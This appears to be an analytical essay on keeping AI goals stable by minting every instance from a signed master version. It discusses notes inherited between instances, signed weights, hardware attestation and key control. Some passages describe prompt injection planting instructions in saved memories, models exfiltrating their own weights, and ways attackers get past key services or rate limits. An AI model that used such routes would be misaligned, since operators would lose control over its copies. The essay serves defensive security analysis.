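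Boudry also doubts that intelligence brings a wish to escape. He notes that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so the comparison is weak evidence about agents that can write software and spend money. He is more persuasive when he predicts that an escape would lead to a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. On this view, an escape would be bad but recoverable, and a control system that occasionally fails would still be worth having.

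The two sides agree more than the exchange suggests. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He objects to the claim that danger is close and to using the precautionary principle as a reason to act, because it tends to ignore what people lose by forgoing a technology. A germline design does discard useful things that instances learn, but it doesn't require anyone to forgo AI.

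### What new instances inherit besides weights

Engineers routinely improve AI agents over many generations without changing the weights. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) lists methods that do this by evolving prompts, written skills, memories, playbooks and tools. The notes that instances leave for their successors can therefore evolve even if the operator copies every instance from a perfect master.

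An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises, shows how this can work. Agents played a game in which they could give up resources to benefit one another. After each round of play, the top half survived, and new agents devised strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over 10 generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable increase.

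Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the models tend to rewrite strategies in a particular direction regardless of which agents survive. The market experiment therefore includes a neutral condition without selection. Such drift is still a problem for an operator, because if a hundred instances summarise the same notes one after another, the instructions may change substantially even though no version outcompetes another.

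As another control, *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) compares a prompt that received material from another agent's prompt with one that went through the same process but received none. The difference shows what the new prompt inherited, as opposed to what changed through paraphrasing. An operator could adapt this control by minting two groups of instances, giving only one of them the old notes, and checking whether the groups behave differently.

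Notes can probably evolve more easily than weights or code. Freitas and Merkle recommend designing replicators so that small changes reliably break them, because a broken replicator has no descendants. Hintze's first program had this property by accident, since one wrong character usually broke it. But working notes are ordinary prose, so someone can change almost any sentence in them and the next instance will still be able to follow them.

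The copying machinery can also pass on changes. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix, who imagined a robot arm with a construction error that makes it build arms with the same error, so the defect spreads even though the blueprint is correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared a similar possibility to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change in DNA. In a germline design, the software that creates new instances plays the role of the arm. If coding agents maintain that software, one of them could add a line to the start-up instructions, and every later instance would begin with that line even though the weights would still pass every check. The master's protections therefore also have to cover the copying software, the default prompt and the standard tools.

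Blocking every such route may be impossible, so it helps to know how much inheritance is too much. Let *w* be the number of new instances that a carrier of some trait gives rise to for each one from an ordinary instance, and let *h* be the fraction of the carrier's new instances that inherit the trait. While the trait is rare, its share of the population multiplies by about *w* × *h* each round, so it spreads only if

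*w* × *h* > 1

For the habit that doubles copying, *w* is 2, so the trait spreads only if more than half of the new instances inherit it. Suppose 10% of instances have the trait. If 40% of new instances inherit it, that share falls to 7% after one round and 5% after the next. If 90% inherit it, the share rises to 16% after one round and eventually settles at 80%. Inheritance therefore doesn't have to be zero to stop a trait from spreading, but the safe level depends on the trait. One that multiplies copying by ten spreads if just over 10% of new instances inherit it.

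*h* doesn't stay fixed either. A note containing an instruction to include it in every handover is more likely to reach the next instance, so a leaky system favours notes that leak better. This is the antibiotic problem again, and here partial improvements do give an advantage. Starting every instance with blank notes, or with notes that someone outside the population has approved, removes the most direct route. But instances also read shared documents, code and web pages that earlier instances wrote, and the operator can't erase all of those between generations.

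Rana and Singh propose that developers keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tool libraries and deployment settings as well as for models. These records could show which instances had received a trait and where it came from, but they wouldn't stop it from spreading.

### Selection among master versions

Master versions have descendants even when instances don't. A developer usually builds the next master on the last one, or at least keeps what worked. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) observes that variants that perform well are more likely to be reused, refined or deployed. New masters can also inherit from models outside their own line. Gilestro's *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) treats retraining on other models' outputs and averaging models' weights as forms of reproduction, and applies population genetics to them.

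If customers keep starting twice as many instances of one master as of its rivals, its share grows just as the copying habit did, from 10% to 18% to 31%. Even a single operator selects when it trains five candidates and releases the one with the best test scores, and that choice affects every instance created until the next release.

Boudry quotes a warning from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that even if AI companies select for docility, the platforms that use their models may select for engagement, virality or the ability to get past filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, since many people with different tastes bred dogs and crops without a central plan. If some AI breeders want addictive products, Boudry argues, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes.

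This is a good reply to the claim that competition between companies will breed AIs that want to dominate, but it is less useful to an operator trying to keep a goal constant. If customers slightly prefer whichever master flatters them more, the master may be much more flattering after ten releases than anyone intended. It doesn't matter much whether that counts as blind evolution or domestication.

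Breeders can also select only for what they can observe. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. If a new master failed badly on one task in a million, a test of 10,000 tasks would miss the problem 99% of the time, but a million instances each doing one task a day would produce about one such failure a day. Boudry accepts that judging by behaviour carries some risk, and adds that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a mistake in a master version affects every instance copied from it, whereas a dog breeder's mistake affects only one litter at first.

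Selection among masters is at least much slower and easier to watch than selection among instances. A company might release a few masters a year, each after a decision that people can record and review, whereas self-copying instances could go through many generations in a day. Exact copying also keeps a goal that nobody tests for fixed between releases. But retraining for a new release can change that goal, and the usual scores for speed, price and accuracy would not reveal the change.

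## Golden images, immutable servers and hosted AI models

Companies that run online services already make large numbers of machines from master copies. Engineers call such a copy a golden image, a snapshot of a computer's whole disk with the operating system, programs and settings installed and tested. To get a new server, the operator starts a computer from the snapshot. The computer is usually a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that shares real hardware with others. This practice is probably the closest precedent for a germline design, and engineers adopted it to solve a problem that looks a lot like goal drift.

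### How servers drift apart

Suppose a shop runs its website on ten identical servers. One server keeps crashing, so an engineer logs in and edits a settings file, but forgets to make the same change on the other nine. A month later, someone installs a newer code library on a few of the servers to fix a different fault. If engineers make ten such fixes, each on a random half of the servers, there are 1,024 possible combinations of fixes, and the chance that no two servers match is about 96%.

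In *Configuration Drift*, the software engineer Kief Morris (2012) uses the title phrase to describe how running servers grow increasingly different through manual changes, updates and "general entropy". The harm often comes later. IBM gives the example of an administrator who fixes one server in a group that shares traffic. Everything keeps working, but the fix may have added a library that conflicts with a future update.

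After enough changes to a server, nobody knows what is on it. Chad Fowler's *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (2013) describes old servers that run important scheduled jobs only one person knows about, and that accept new software only if someone installs it in a particular way. Engineers become equally afraid to change such a server and to replace it. Each change probably made sense to whoever made it. An AI instance that has been adding to its own notes for a year could end up in a similar state.

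One remedy is a tool that keeps re-applying a written specification of how each server should be set up. If someone edits a specified setting by hand, the tool changes it back. But the tool can't correct drift in anything the specification leaves out, as Martin Fowler pointed out in *Phoenix Server* (2012). Morris added that most teams specify only the most important parts, because covering the rest takes more and more work for less and less benefit. An operator who scanned AI instances' notes for a list of known problems would likewise miss any problem that wasn't on the list.

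The other remedy is to rebuild servers often, which removes drift whether or not anyone has noticed it. In 2012 Morris recommended using both.

### Replacing servers instead of changing them

A year later, Morris took frequent rebuilding to its conclusion in *Immutable Server* (2013). After a server starts work, nobody modifies it at all. A change goes through four steps:

1. An engineer makes the change in the image.
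2. Automated tests check the new image.
3. If it passes, the operator starts new servers from it.
4. The operator shuts down the old servers.

Chad Fowler described the same approach ten days later, and O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits him with coining the term "immutable infrastructure". He argued that if an automated process built a system and nobody has changed it since, most of the problems of old servers disappear. He later told InfoQ that a server that someone does change should be marked for disposal.

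Large companies used this practice too. Morris named Netflix as a leader in it, and noted that Netflix put a high priority on starting new servers quickly, because this let it grow and recover automatically. The approach is now standard advice from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS's *REL08-BP04 Deploy using immutable infrastructure* rules out every change to a running server, including security patches. Instead, the operator builds a new set of servers next to the old one, checks it automatically and gradually moves traffic over. In a canary deployment, a small number of customers use the new version first. In a blue/green deployment, a complete second fleet runs in parallel, and the operator can switch between the two. The old version stays unchanged in case the new one has a fault.

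AWS also recommends watching for drift, even on servers that nobody is supposed to change. "Immutable" describes a rule, and an immutable server's disk is often as easy to write to as any other. The operator enforces the rule by limiting permissions and turning off remote login. Verifying that the image itself is genuine is a separate task that requires signatures and hardware checks.

The precedent is therefore good evidence that an operator can keep very many machines uniform by replacing them from a master. It is weaker evidence that an operator can restrict which machines make copies. A server with the right cloud permissions can start other servers, and it may be able to save its own disk, including any drift, as a new image. Removing these permissions is optional in immutable infrastructure but required in a germline design.

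### What survives the replacement

The shop can't lose its customers' orders every time it replaces a server. *Immutable Server* therefore treats data separately from the image, and counts databases, logs, settings supplied from outside and anything else the programs write while running as data. The operator might send logs to a central machine, keep files on a shared system, or pay another company to run the database. The operator can also keep data on a separate virtual disk, then detach it from the old server and attach it to the new one.

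A fault in this data survives too. Suppose a bug writes a negative price into the shop's database, and any server that reads the price crashes. The operator replaces the crashed server, but the new one reads the same price and crashes. Going back to last month's image removes the bug but leaves the negative price in the database. Morris mentioned that operators can also copy a data disk to supply extra servers, which would copy any fault on it.

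InfoQ asked its panel whether easy replacement discourages engineers from finding out why a server broke. In the shop's case, the team could replace servers all week without finding the bad price. An AI operator who deletes every misbehaving instance might also miss the cause, particularly if it is in notes that the next instance will read.

Morris advised letting few settings differ between servers, and testing changes to those settings where possible. The equivalent for AI would be to let each instance retain only what its job requires, and to test changes to shared notes or prompts as if they were changes to the master.

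### How closely hosted models fit

AI services in late 2026 fit the pattern to different degrees:

| | Who can copy the master | Where lasting differences come from | Who can replace every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable servers | The operator | Data kept outside the image | The operator |
| Hosted closed model | The developer | Saved memories and files | The developer |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who has the file | Further training, plus memories and files | Nobody |
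| Personal agent on a hosted model | The developer | Each user's memories and files | The developer, but the memories may remain |

A hosted closed model comes closest to the germline design. The developer loads one set of weights onto many machines. Customers send text and get text back, but they can't download the weights. A chat without saved memory is like a disposable server, because its context has no effect on the next chat.

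Developers also test a new version before it replaces the old one. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about the model's behaviour, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions. A day later OpenAI launched a new product on the existing GPT-6 Astra. Similarly, an operator of immutable servers would keep using the old image if a new one failed its tests.

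The match with the germline design is weaker on copy authority, because a customer's agent can usually start as many instances as the account's limits allow.

Hosting also shows only that the weights can stay the same, which is less than a germline design is meant to achieve. AWS defines drift as a difference from a server's expected state, which an engineer can write down setting by setting. Nobody can specify a model's goals this way, so a fleet of servers can match its specification while every AI on it has the wrong goal.

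Language models also handle data differently from most server software. The shop's server treats a delivery address as text to store and print. Attackers can sometimes trick such software into running data as commands, but engineers regard this as a bug and can usually fix it. A language model reads its instructions and its data in the same context, so a sentence in a document can change what it tries to do. An instance's aims could therefore change while it runs, even though its weights stay the same.

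### Weights that anyone can copy

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over copying. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and let developers everywhere download, run and adapt it. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so running the model requires a lot of costly hardware, though copying the file requires only storage and time.

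Alibaba's Qwen models show how far such weights can spread. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, cites more than 3 billion downloads in six months from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That figure overstates the number of users, since automated systems often download the same file repeatedly. The number of variants is more relevant to a germline design, and the Qwen team says developers have built more than 300,000 derivative models from Qwen. Anyone who runs many instances of a derivative is using it as a master version, even if nobody protects it.

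In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of these models. They found that the models are widely used in the US economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The products keep the original model's training and behaviour without disclosing its origin, and replacing these derivatives can take months.

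Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States. One of its assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had neither paid a Chinese developer nor had a commercial agreement with one. If Alibaba, which develops Qwen, found a serious fault in the original weights, it could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't replace Airbnb's copies the way a developer can replace a model it hosts itself.

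The committees worry mainly about dependence on China, but copies of American weights would be just as hard to recall. They also reported that someone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing could strip the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu. Every later copy of the altered file would include that change.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a bill of materials for AI among the report's recommendations. This would presumably record the models inside a product, which would help a company find the copies it needs to replace, but only where the people who made each derivative had kept honest records.

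A company can run its own germline design even when a model's weights are published. Airbnb could use its customised model as the master version, but this wouldn't affect anyone else's copies.

### Personal agents that remember

Personal agents depart from the pattern differently, by learning from their users. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes Dots as always-on agents that can handle almost any task. They all launched on GPT-6 Astra, but each has its own cloud computer and browser and learns its user's preferences. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, learns from conversations and keeps "getting sharper along the way", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*.

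The weights are uniform, but the agents are supposed to become different from one another. An engineer would count a server's accumulated differences as drift, but in a personal agent they are much of what the customer pays for. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine that holds both the agent and the user's data. Wiping the machine would remove any bad habits the agent had picked up, but also what it had learned about its user, and few customers would accept that often. If the operator keeps the memories and replaces everything else, the agent is in the same position as the shop's new server with the old database.

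Ordinary chatbots now have some of this too. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory lets new conversations begin with shared context instead of from scratch. A related feature, Computer History, draws on what a person does in apps and websites. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI warns this feature increases the risk of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the AI will read. If a malicious website got such an instruction into a saved memory, the model could follow it in later chats that loaded the memory, even though each chat started from the correct weights.

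A memory that stays with one person's agent can cause harm for years without spreading. It becomes a problem for the whole population if people copy it into other agents, for instance because a company wants fifty more agents like one that works well. It could also spread through training. IT Brief New Zealand notes that a chat may include the contents of relevant memories, and that OpenAI may use chats to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. One agent's memory could therefore influence the weights of a later model, and every agent that runs on that model would start with that influence.

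## Signed weights and hardware roots of trust

A germline design must guarantee that every new instance comes from the master version and that nobody can start instances outside the authorised process. Digital signatures easily provide the first guarantee. The second is much harder because it depends on keeping the weights secret and controlling the computers that could run them.

With all the protections in place, a machine begins running the master in six steps:

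1. The operator computes a hash of the master version, a short fingerprint of its contents.
2. Authorised people sign the hash with a private key.
3. The machine that will run the model starts through verified boot, which allows only approved software.
4. The machine's hardware produces an attestation, a signed report of what it is running.
5. A key service checks the attestation and sends the machine the key that decrypts the weights.
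6. The machine decrypts the weights, hashes them again, and loads them only if the result matches the signed hash.

The first two steps happen once for each master version, and the other four happen every time a machine loads it.

### Hashing and signing the master

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight out of a trillion gives a completely different hash. Other files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than possible hashes, but the only known way to find one is to try files until one matches. At 10²¹ tries a second, this would take more than 10⁴⁸ years.

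A hash alone doesn't show who approved the file, because anyone able to replace the master could publish a new hash with it. The operator therefore signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret. Any machine can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash.

A large model usually consists of many files, and swapping one of them could change its behaviour. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that hashes each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the whole list. The list can include settings and datasets as well as weights, so an operator could also add the default prompt and the minting software.

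A master's signature stays valid after the master is replaced, so if the operator finds a fault in the March version and replaces it in April, the March files will still pass the signature check. Machines therefore also need a list of withdrawn versions, or a rule against loading anything older than a given version number.

### Proving what a machine is running

Someone who controls a machine could delete the signature check, or install their own public key and load anything they like. So something has to check the machine's software, and that component has to be checked in turn. The chain ends at a root of trust, a component, usually built into a chip, that everyone has to assume is correct.

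In verified boot, when a machine powers on, it first runs code that nobody can rewrite. This code checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the software that runs the AI. If a check fails, the machine stops. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting advanced models, would also require each AI chip to accept only firmware (its built-in operating software) that the manufacturer had signed, even if an attacker fully controlled the computer around it. Otherwise an attacker could install firmware that turned off all the other protections.

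A remote operator can't see whether any of this happened, so the machine also needs attestation. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software it loads. The hardware puts these hashes, called measurements, into a report and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes two roles on the receiving side. A verifier checks that the report is genuine and that the measurements match the expected values. A relying party, which controls something valuable such as a decryption key, then decides whether to release it.

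In their example, an encrypted AI model sits on a cloud server. The software that will run the model creates a new pair of keys and includes the public key in the attestation request. If the report passes, the relying party uses that public key to encrypt the model's decryption key, and sends it back. Only the software that created the pair can decrypt this message. The software then decrypts the model inside a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the hardware closes off even from the machine's operating system.

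An operator can enforce minting when it releases the decryption key, because someone who has copied the entire encrypted master still can't run it without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends logging every use of the key service. For especially risky models, it suggests keeping the service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. While the service is offline, no additional machine can start running the master.

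However, the key service counts machines rather than instances. Once a machine has loaded the weights, it can run many instances without requesting the key again. The software on the machine therefore has to enforce the rule that working instances can't start others, and the attestation has to cover that software.

Attackers can also target the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account with a cloud company. The attacker could then decrypt the weights by making a simple edit to the key service's access policy, without attacking the chips. The developer can avoid this by running the service on its own machine, but then has to build and secure it. The service could also run inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves, but this is difficult with some current systems, which have no permanent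 storage there.

### Sharing control of the keys

Whoever controls the signing key decides which file counts as the master version, so giving that key to one person is risky. In threshold signing, several people or machines hold shares of a private key, and a set number of them must cooperate to sign.

Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of three holders gets one point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. To require three holders instead of two, the scheme uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real schemes do this arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a very large prime.

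In threshold signing, each holder uses a share of the key to calculate part of a signature, without pooling the shares. The parts combine into an ordinary signature that any machine can check. If the holders also create the shares jointly, the complete key never has to exist anywhere.

Suppose three of five holders must agree to sign, and each share has an independent 1% chance of theft in a given year. The chance that a thief gets at least three shares is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The group can also lose two shares and still sign. But if all five holders keep their shares on the same type of device, one flaw could expose every share. The calculation would not apply to this common-cause failure because it assumes independent thefts.

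The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. It also requires links between sites to use two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers.

A key that signs every new release has to be easy to access, which makes it easier to steal. Operators can limit the damage by keeping a separate root key on a device that never connects to a network. They use it only to sign certificates that name the current working keys. Machines store the root's public key and accept any working key it certifies. If a working key leaks, the operator uses the root key to revoke it and certify a new one, and the machines need only the updated certificates. A leak of the root key is far worse, because the thief could certify new keys that the machines would accept.

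### Systems in 2025 and 2026

Software for signing models is available. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release in April 2025. The software works with ordinary keys, company certificates or Sigstore, a public signing service that ties a signature to the signer's online identity. Sigstore also records signing events in a public log, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. If a thief used a developer's identity to sign a false master, the developer could discover the unexpected entry, provided somebody was watching the log. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing format, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

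Apple has gone further by making other devices withhold their data from any server that fails the checks. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, introduced in 2024, that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Its servers run only code that Apple has signed, and the same kind of protection covers the model files. Apple publishes the measurements of each software release in a log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. A user's phone encrypts its request so that only servers whose attestation matches a release in the log can read it. Apple designed this to protect users' data, but an operator could similarly protect a master version by withholding the decryption key from servers that fail the checks.

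In 2026 Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation there relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data. A dishonest or careless chipmaker could therefore not defeat attestation alone. Apple also keeps a ledger of all the hardware in the Google part of the service. It planned to phase in all the protections over a summer preview.

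AI chips now support much of the chain. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of the speed of unprotected use, so lost speed is becoming a weaker reason to go without protection. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 system puts 72 AI chips, 36 ordinary processors and the links between them inside one protected area. A large model may need many chips at once, and without this protection an attacker could read the weights as they pass between chips. NVIDIA also offers a version for AI developers who rent dedicated machines in someone else's data centre, so that they don't have to trust the data centre's owner.

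A developer might also want to send its weights to a customer's own servers. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an early version of a standard for this from the company OPAQUE. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware shows that it meets conditions the developer has signed, and the developer can withdraw access later. The key service sends a new challenge each time, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. The 91 public tests use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on AI chips, so passing them shows only that the logic works.

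Much of the current work on protecting weights follows a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, Irregular, the report identifies 38 distinct types of attack and defines five levels of security. The top level, SL5, is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an attacker as having the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their task force wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029 and started with buildings and chips because these take years to change.

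By their account, the chips weren't ready in March 2026. On Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation before Rubin, some of the protection depended on the ordinary processor next to the AI chip. Commercial designs also weren't meant to resist physical attacks. Pogorelec notes that such attacks are real, and researchers have documented them for chips of this kind. An attacker who extracts a chip's attestation key can sign false reports that a verifier can't distinguish from genuine ones by their signatures.

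### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. Adding attestation and key release prevents more failures, but the scheme can still fail in several ways.

| What happens | Signature check alone | With attestation and key release |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the stored weights | Detects it | Detects it |
| Someone removes the signature check from a machine | No help | Machine gets no key |
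| A thief copies the encrypted weights | No help | Thief can't run them |
| A thief copies readable weights | No help | No help |
| Training gave the master a bad goal | No help | No help |
| A document changes what an instance is trying to do | No help | No help |

*Position*, a 2025 conference paper on the supply chain for machine-learning models, lists risks that include attackers replacing a model with a malicious one and developers training a model on poisoned data. Signing helps with the first risk because a signature shows whether the file has changed since it was signed. It doesn't show whether the model was safe to begin with. A developer may sign a poisoned model in good faith, and every machine will then correctly report that it has the approved file.

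Attestation doesn't reveal changed aims in a running instance either. In the system Bartock and colleagues describe, the measurements record the software's state at startup. Text an instance reads later doesn't affect these measurements, so a new report would look the same even if the instance's aims had changed.

### Machines that don't check

The main weakness of signed weights is that a signature can block altered copies only on machines that check it. If Moonshot AI signed Kimi K3, users could confirm that a download was genuine, but anyone with enough hardware could still run an altered copy. Airbnb's customised Qwen models would fail a check against Alibaba's signature but work just as well.

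A germline design depends on nobody outside the process ever getting a readable copy of the weights. Encrypting the weights only while the model is running can leave them exposed during training, testing and backup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may expose the weights. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI companies still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops. A developer could train inside a trusted execution environment from the beginning, or destroy the unencrypted files after preparing the encrypted master.

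In tests, AI models have become much better at copying models onto other machines. An operator therefore has to protect the weights from its own instances as well as from human thieves. Thiergart and colleagues classify a model that tries to smuggle out its own weights as an insider threat. Many defences against spies also work against such a model, but their first draft includes none designed specifically for it.

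One of the shared defences limits how much data can leave the network per second, and doesn't rely on detecting the theft. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in a sealed part of the network and enforce the limit in hardware. At 10 kilobytes per second, a 1.4-terabyte model, about the size of Kimi K3, would take more than four years to leak. But the limit also applies to useful output. A million instances, each writing 50 word fragments per second at 4 bytes per fragment, would send out 200 megabytes per second. A limit high enough to allow this would let the whole model out in about two hours.

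Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the sealed area. They suggest reducing that output, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning or keeping data-heavy work inside the area. This approach suits a small group of AI researchers in one building better than a million instances that serve customers around the world.

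Thiergart and colleagues warn that even under strict rules about which programs may use the weights, an attacker could combine operations that are each allowed into a sequence that leaks data, and that current AI chips can't prevent this. They propose approving whole sequences of operations, or allowing only combined programs that someone has checked as a unit.

If readable weights leak, only control over computing hardware can limit the copies. An operator can control its own machines, but a thief would look for others. Large models make this a little harder for the thief, because holding 1.4 terabytes takes at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and data centres with many such chips are fairly easy to find. Governments and chipmakers could in principle require all of these chips to run only signed models, but they would have to agree on who may sign, and chips already sold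 without the restriction would keep working. Even with such a requirement, a smaller model trained on the master's outputs might run on an ordinary computer.

A competitor could also train a similar model without stealing any weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the know-how behind an AI system, unlike its weights, doesn't exist as one file that a company can lock away. Some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

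### Replacing the cryptography

Everything above assumes that the keys stay secret and the underlying mathematical problems stay hard to solve. Neither is guaranteed to last. SHA-1, a hash function from 1995, was a standard choice for years, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A large enough quantum computer would break the most common kinds of signature. In May 2026 Apple published its implementations of two algorithms designed to withstand such computers, one for signatures and one for exchanging keys, with mathematical proofs that its code is correct.

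To replace a signing key, the operator uses the old key to sign a statement naming the new one. Machines check the statement with the old public key and accept the new key from then on. The operator can switch to a new algorithm in the same way, but has to hash the master again with the new function and sign it with the new key while the old protections still work. After the old algorithm breaks, anyone can forge a statement naming a different new key. A machine that was switched off during the change would then find two statements that both appear valid, and would need a record from before the break, such as a public log, to tell which one is genuine.

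Keys built into hardware are slower to replace. In the design Thiergart and colleagues propose, AI chips check their firmware with keys that the manufacturer built in. The operator can't replace those keys with a software update, so it eventually has to replace the chips, unless the manufacturer built in spare keys and a second algorithm. When it does, the old machines have to help establish that the new ones can be trusted.

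Secrecy can't be renewed in the same way. If a thief copied the encrypted master in 2026 and recorded the exchange that delivered its key, switching to a better algorithm in 2036 would not protect that copy. The NIST example encrypts the key with RSA, which a large quantum computer would break. With such a computer, the thief could recover the key from the recording and decrypt the weights. Before releasing even an encrypted copy, an operator who wants to keep a master secret for decades therefore has to choose algorithms that will stay secure that long.

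Each handover could also introduce a mistake, and the risk accumulates. Suppose an operator replaces its cryptography every ten years, and each replacement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the chain of trust. The chain would have about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, but almost no chance of lasting a hundred thousand. A 90% chance of lasting a trillion years, or 100 billion replacements, would require a risk of no more than about one in a trillion per replacement.

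## The error-correction argument for trillion-year goal stability

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions (a trillion years is about 70 times the age of the universe). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task the institution needs to survive. Such an institution wouldn't have to rely on people, whose goals differ from its own and change between generations. It would keep a stored original, much as a germline design keeps a master version.

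### The premises

The argument needs six things to be true, and its authors are more confident about some than others.

| Premise | Confidence of Finnveden and colleagues |
|---|---|
| An AI mind can hold goals in enough detail to judge new situations | Solid, given AGI |
| The institution can store that mind's data exactly | Solid: errors are "extremely unlikely" even over billions of years |
| The institution can compute with the data exactly | Solid, because theorems support it |
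| Developers can align AI with the stored goals | Less certain: they "suspect" that enough time and effort would do it |
| The institution can contain drift as its AIs learn | Less certain: "more likely than not" |
| The institution can prevent disruption from outside | Their best guess is yes, with a few exceptions |

The institution stores a mind because a written constitution leaves too much open to interpretation in situations its writers never imagined. The institution could start up the mind and ask it what to do. The mind could be a whole-brain emulation (a digital copy of a particular person's brain) or an AI designed for the purpose. It could be committed to democratic decisions, for example, or to a ban on certain weapons.

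The alignment premise is about what people could eventually do, since nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could one day become more reliable than human officials, because developers could test it in many simulated emergencies and might learn to read its thoughts directly. One reader found this hard to reconcile with the common pessimism about alignment. Finnveden replied by quoting Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist, who thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will manage it in time and on the first serious attempt.

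The paper's argument for the premise about disruption assumes an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically. This institution could spread copies of everything it needs around the planet, so only a global event could destroy it. Natural disasters on that scale threaten civilisation mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for a few years, and an AI institution could prepare by using other sources of energy. It could also watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing institution. The Sun's expansion will end life on Earth in a few billion years, so the institution would have to move into space during the first 1% of the trillion years. Finnveden and colleagues allow exceptions for a more powerful alien civilisation, the eventual end of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupts the whole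 universe.

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about millions of years than about trillions, which they describe as plausible. Both claims concern what is possible, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about whether anyone would choose such stability. The claims are still bold for an argument with six premises. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 53%. The premises probably aren't independent, since a civilisation advanced enough to satisfy one is more likely to satisfy the rest, and this raises the chance that all six are true.

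### Keeping stored data exact

The simplest error-correcting code is repetition. A computer stores each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If one copy flips and the computer reads 010, a repair program takes the majority value, 0, and writes 000 back. The code fails only if at least two of the three copies flip before the repair.

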